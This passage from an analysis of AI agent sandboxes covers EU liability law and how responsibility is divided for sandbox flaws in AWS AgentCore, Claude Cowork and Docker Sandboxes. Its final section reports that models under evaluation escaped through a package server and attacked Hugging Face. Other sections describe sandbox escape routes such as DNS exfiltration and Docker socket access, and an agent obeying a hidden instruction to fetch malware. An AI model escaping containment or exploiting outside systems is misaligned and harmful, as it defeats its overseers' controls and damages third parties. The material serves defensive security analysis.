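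The contracts can also hinder good security practice. Daytona forbids customers to test its systems for vulnerabilities without written permission, and E2B has a similar ban. A customer who follows CoSAI's advice to test the sandbox before each run should therefore get permission first, even if the test is as harmless as trying a connection the customer's own sandbox should block. Both companies also forbid malware, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction to download some could put an innocent customer in breach.

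### What the law requires

Some duties apply regardless of the contract. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that companies place on the market. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it.

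The Act classes hypervisors and container runtimes as important products, which face stricter assessment. It covers a cloud service when the service is part of a product that couldn't work without it, so a sandbox rented purely as a service may fall outside the Act. Open-source developers who don't supply their software commercially are largely exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties. The Act therefore addresses unsafe defaults in commercial frameworks and sandbox software, but places few duties on companies that only use such software.

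The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, deals with compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect if supplying it was within the manufacturer's control, and a contract can't exclude this liability. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

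The directive would probably not help the wholesaler, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, loss of property that isn't used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally at all. A developer might have a claim if a defect in her coding agent's sandbox let the agent destroy her family photographs, but a company whose supplier prices leak has to rely on its contract and on ordinary national law.

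Deployers have legal duties of their own when personal data is involved. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data must take security measures appropriate to the risk. A cloud provider that processes the data on its behalf has a separate security duty. If the supplier's spreadsheet contained the names and telephone numbers of its sales staff, the wholesaler would have to protect those details. Renting a sandbox wouldn't transfer that duty to the provider.

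## When the parties disagree about whose flaw it is

If the wholesale company lost data because of a rented sandbox, the provider might say the sandbox had worked as designed. Sandbox makers and the researchers who test their products often disagree about whether a sandbox worked as designed, and the answer affects who has to make changes.

### One folder, three explanations

Suppose the wholesaler attaches a folder of suppliers' files to a sandbox, and a hostile program inside the sandbox alters one of the files. The cause could be a vulnerability, a documented limitation or a misconfiguration.

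| Cause | What happened | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The company attached the folder as read-only, but the program could write to it anyway | The maker corrects the product, and the company installs the correction |
| Documented limitation | The maker had stated that attached folders are always writable | The company attaches a copy of the files or chooses another product |
| Misconfiguration | The read-only setting works, but the company attached the folder as writable | The company changes the setting |

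INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for coding agents. The flaw left a folder writable after the operator had attached it as read-only.

A maker can turn a vulnerability into a documented limitation by changing its documentation instead of its software. New customers can then allow for the weakness, but a customer who chose the product based on the old description is no safer and may never see the new one. A misconfiguration can also be partly the maker's fault if the unsafe setting was the default or came from an example that customers copy.

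A deployer therefore learns less from the label than from asking what the maker promised, what the default was, who could change it, and who could detect the failure.

Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* describes how makers classified the same problem differently. Pillar told the makers of several coding tools that an agent with access to the Docker socket could get out of its sandbox. One maker paid for the report but marked it as informational because users have to allow access to the socket explicitly, in effect treating the problem as a possible misconfiguration. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explains the risks. The first maker's default supports its position. Pointing to documentation is a weaker answer, unless users are likely to read it before they start work.

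### What a CVE identifier settles

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-18171, is the number of an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Customers can use it to match a researcher's report to the maker's patch and to warnings from scanning software. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, authorises organisations to assign the numbers. Many of them are software makers, who assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

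An identifier therefore usually means that an authorised organisation, often the maker, has accepted that a vulnerability exists. It doesn't establish whether anyone has exploited the flaw, who should pay for the damage, or whether the customer's settings made matters worse. The lack of an identifier proves even less, because a maker that considers a behaviour intended has no reason to assign one.

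This makes it risky to compare products by counting identifiers. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 identifiers for the product in 2026, with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. The count depends partly on how readily Docker calls something a vulnerability, so it might mislead a buyer who takes it as a sign of a poor product. One of the 12 covers name lookups that got past the sandbox's network rules. Six months earlier, AWS had decided to describe similar behaviour in its own product as intended.

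### Name lookups from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter that runs the programs a model writes. Customers can choose a network setting called Sandbox mode, which AWS originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names, which was enough to exchange data with an outside server.

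BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, citing "other factors". In December it decided to change the description of Sandbox mode instead. A week later it gave the finding a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, even though it considered the behavior intended, and gave the researcher a $100 gift card.

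AWS blocked this use of name lookups on 15 April 2026. That was 226 days after the first report but only 30 days after BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March.

In a public statement that BeyondTrust reprints, AWS wrote that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode lets code use S3, Amazon's file storage, and AWS explained that the code needs name lookups to reach S3. For complete isolation, AWS pointed customers to VPC mode, in which the interpreter connects to a private network that the customer controls. The customer can filter the lookups there, though this takes more work to set up.

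AWS had to weigh security against a real need, since customers had asked for access to S3 from Sandbox mode. But that access requires lookups only for Amazon's own addresses. Unit 42, which independently reported the same problem in November 2025, found that the interpreter could also look up names unrelated to Amazon. The April correction shows that AWS could close the channel, although the withdrawn fix suggests that this may have been harder than it looked.

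This behaviour was a vulnerability under the original description. The revised description, in AWS's *Resource management*, refers only to "limited external network access", which makes the same behaviour a documented limitation. A company that had chosen Sandbox mode because of the earlier wording still had grounds to expect a correction, or at least a direct warning.

The default doesn't help AWS's case much. A customer who creates a custom interpreter has to choose a network mode, and one who chose Sandbox mode was following AWS's description. AWS also recommended that mode for production work with S3. Customers who used AWS's ready-made interpreter, which AWS describes as having the most restrictive options, didn't choose a network mode at all. However, AWS's automated settings check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks both Sandbox mode and the fully open Public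 mode as non-compliant, so a customer who ran it would at least learn that Sandbox mode did not count as private.

Only AWS could change how Sandbox mode worked. Customers could move to VPC mode, which AWS says requires replacing the interpreter, but they first needed to know there was a reason to move.

Companies using the sandbox could have found the problem from inside it, but only with the right test. Unit 42 found it by looking up an ordinary public domain name. The lookup would have failed in a fully isolated sandbox, but it returned a result. When BeyondTrust tried to contact an outside server, the attempt appeared to fail, even though the name lookup had reached the server. A company that followed CoSAI's advice to test its sandbox but tried only a forbidden connection might have concluded that the isolation worked.

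The answers make AWS responsible for the network failure, at least until it changed the description. Responsibility for the possible damage is less one-sided, because the interpreter could leak only what its role in the customer's account allowed it to read, and the customer chose that role. But BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all of an account's S3 storage and stored secrets, so some customers had probably given the interpreter too much access by following AWS's example.

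AWS's responses to Unit 42 also show that one report can contain several kinds of problem. AWS documented the name lookups and changed the service's defaults to make it harder for an outsider to steal an agent's credentials through a flaw in a web application. It said that the internal storage address was expected to be visible to the code, because the address allowed only limited uploads of log data.

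The Hacker News reported in March that the name lookup problem had no CVE identifier. AWS later assigned one to a flaw in AgentCore's managed harness that it fixed on its own servers, so AgentCore being a hosted service doesn't explain why the name lookup problem had none.

Docker made the opposite choice about its sandbox. According to Docker's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the sandbox applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups. Docker's threat model treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted, so a way to send data past the allowlist counted as a failure of the product. Docker's severity score of 5.7 doesn't show that the flaw was less serious than AWS's, because the two companies used different versions of the scale.

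### Claude Cowork and the rest of the Mac

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Claude Cowork shared a Mac's whole file system with its virtual machine, not just the folders the user had connected. Code that exploited a flaw in the guest kernel could therefore read and change files outside those folders.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as informative and didn't issue a fix. In vulnerability reporting programmes, "informative" usually means that a report is useful but doesn't require a fix. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but anyone who runs the agent locally is still exposed. Accomplish AI put the number of affected Mac users at about 500,000. The article also calls the problem patched, which is accurate only for cloud users.

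The Hacker News doesn't give Anthropic's reasons, but there is a case for its decision. The researchers needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, which Anthropic didn't write. That flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-46331, and Linux's developers are responsible for fixing it. Without it or a similar flaw, the agent's ordinary account couldn't see the rest of the Mac.

The case against is stronger. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel normally still faces a barrier to the user's files, but Cowork removed that barrier by sharing the whole file system. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argued that new kernel flaws of this type appear regularly, so fixing one leaves the app exposed to the next. The identifier covers the kernel flaw but not the decision to share the file system, and a user who checked only that Linux was up to date would miss the larger problem.

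Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the rest read-only. The first option is better, because read-only access would still let hostile code read passwords and cloud keys.

The hardest of the four questions here is what Anthropic promised. A user who connects one folder will reasonably assume that the agent can't reach the others, but that assumption is based on the product's design, which is weaker evidence of a promise than a written guarantee like the one for AgentCore. The other three questions are easier. Anthropic chose what the virtual machine shared, and users had no setting to limit it, although they could move to the cloud. Users were also unlikely to notice a problem, because the researchers saw no permission prompt when the agent reached the other files.

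Anthropic was therefore the party best able to prevent the failure, however it classified the report. The new default protects users who never open the settings, but not someone who runs Cowork locally because company rules forbid sending files to the cloud. That person needs either a corrected app or a separate Mac with nothing else of value on it.

Docker had a similar problem two months later and rated it critical. The Hacker News describes Docker's announcement of CVE-2026-77179, a flaw that let code in a Docker Sandboxes virtual machine read and change any file the user's account could reach on a Mac. Docker's file-sharing software failed to keep code inside the shared folder, while Cowork's shared what Anthropic had set it to share and relied on the guest kernel to hide most of it. For the user, though, hostile code reached the same files in both cases.

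### An approved key sent to an unapproved address

Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's keys in a credential proxy and lets her install kits, which are packages that configure an agent. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a developer who uses a recent kit from another publisher must approve the addresses to which the proxy may send each service's key.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's account of the flaw, in which the proxy recorded the approved addresses but didn't enforce them, so a modified kit could cause a key to be sent to an attacker. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026.

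Judged by the four questions, this flaw was clearly Docker's. Docker had promised developers control over the destination, but a developer who used the feature as intended didn't get it. No setting would have made the proxy enforce the approved addresses, so before the update a developer could only avoid third-party kits or keep valuable keys out of the proxy. The publisher of a malicious kit would be to blame for the attack itself, but Docker had added the approval step to protect developers from kits they couldn't fully trust.

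Docker and Endor Labs, the security company that found the flaw, agreed that it was a vulnerability but apparently not on its severity. Docker scored it 5.6 out of 10. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Endor Labs scored it 8.2. Docker's lower score takes into account that the developer must already have approved the service and must then start the modified kit. Those conditions give little protection to a developer who updates kits automatically and keeps a powerful GitHub key in the proxy.

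The developer would also have had trouble noticing the theft. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the security logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to the request, so the connection looked legitimate. The company that issued the key might see unusual use, and the developer might see it on a bill. PCQuest therefore recommends checking accounts and usage records as well as installing the update. It adds that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

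Daytona (2026) had a similar difficulty with a flaw that exposed its customers' credentials inside their own sandboxes. Anyone who stole a credential could have used it to reach the customer's other sandboxes, and the activity would have looked normal in Daytona's audit logs. Daytona accepted that the flaw was its own and fixed it on its servers less than five hours after receiving the report.

Daytona's customers got its fix automatically, but Docker's users have to install theirs. Once a developer has had a reasonable time to install a fix, she or her employer becomes responsible for staying on the old version. Updating doesn't make a stolen key safe, so anyone who ran a suspicious kit also needs to replace the keys it could have obtained.

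### Three parties to the Hugging Face breach

Responsibility for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to assign, because three organisations controlled different parts of what went wrong. OpenAI ran the evaluation. The models got out through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Hugging Face chose the long-lived credentials that made the damage worse.

JFrog published CVE identifiers for flaws in Artifactory on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The identifiers establish that the server was vulnerable, but not how to divide responsibility for the break-in. The answers below are inferences from what each organisation controlled.

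| Question | OpenAI | JFrog | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had it promised? | Probably nothing to Hugging Face about this test | A package server that enforces its access rules | To protect its own users' data |
| What default did it choose? | The network connections available in the test | Artifactory's standard settings | The lifetime and rights of its credentials |
| What could it have changed beforehand? | It could have installed the packages in advance and removed the connection to the server | It could have looked harder for flaws, but couldn't patch the ones it didn't know about | It could have replaced the permanent database password and the reusable network key |
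| What could it have detected? | The models' actions during the test | Little, if OpenAI operated the server | Unusual activity on its own network |

The question about promises doesn't help much here. A customer can compare a sandbox with its description, but Hugging Face hadn't chosen OpenAI's test environment and had no reason to read about it. OpenAI has a duty not to let its models attack outsiders, whether or not it promised them anything.

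Detection depended on speed as well as access to records. CoSAI counts 17,600 actions by the attacking models over four and a half days. That is:

17,600 ÷ (4.5 × 24) = about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds

Someone checking the logs once a day could have found nearly 4,000 new actions each time. Either company would have needed an alert that automatically stopped the activity, for example by suspending a session or credential after unusual use.

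OpenAI bears the main responsibility for the escape. It was testing how well its models could exploit software, so it had more reason than most deployers to expect an attack on any service the models could reach. It could not have patched a flaw nobody knew about, but it didn't need to know about the flaw to see that a package server with its own internet connection was a risk.

Once JFrog knew of the flaws in Artifactory, it was responsible for correcting them. Whether it should have found them earlier depends on how it developed and tested the software, and the identifiers don't include that information.

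Hugging Face's weak credentials don't excuse the attack, but they matter to its users, who could expect it to limit the damage from any break-in, whoever caused it. To divide the cost between OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigator would have to estimate how far the models would have got if the password and the network key had expired, and answering the four questions wouldn't provide that estimate.
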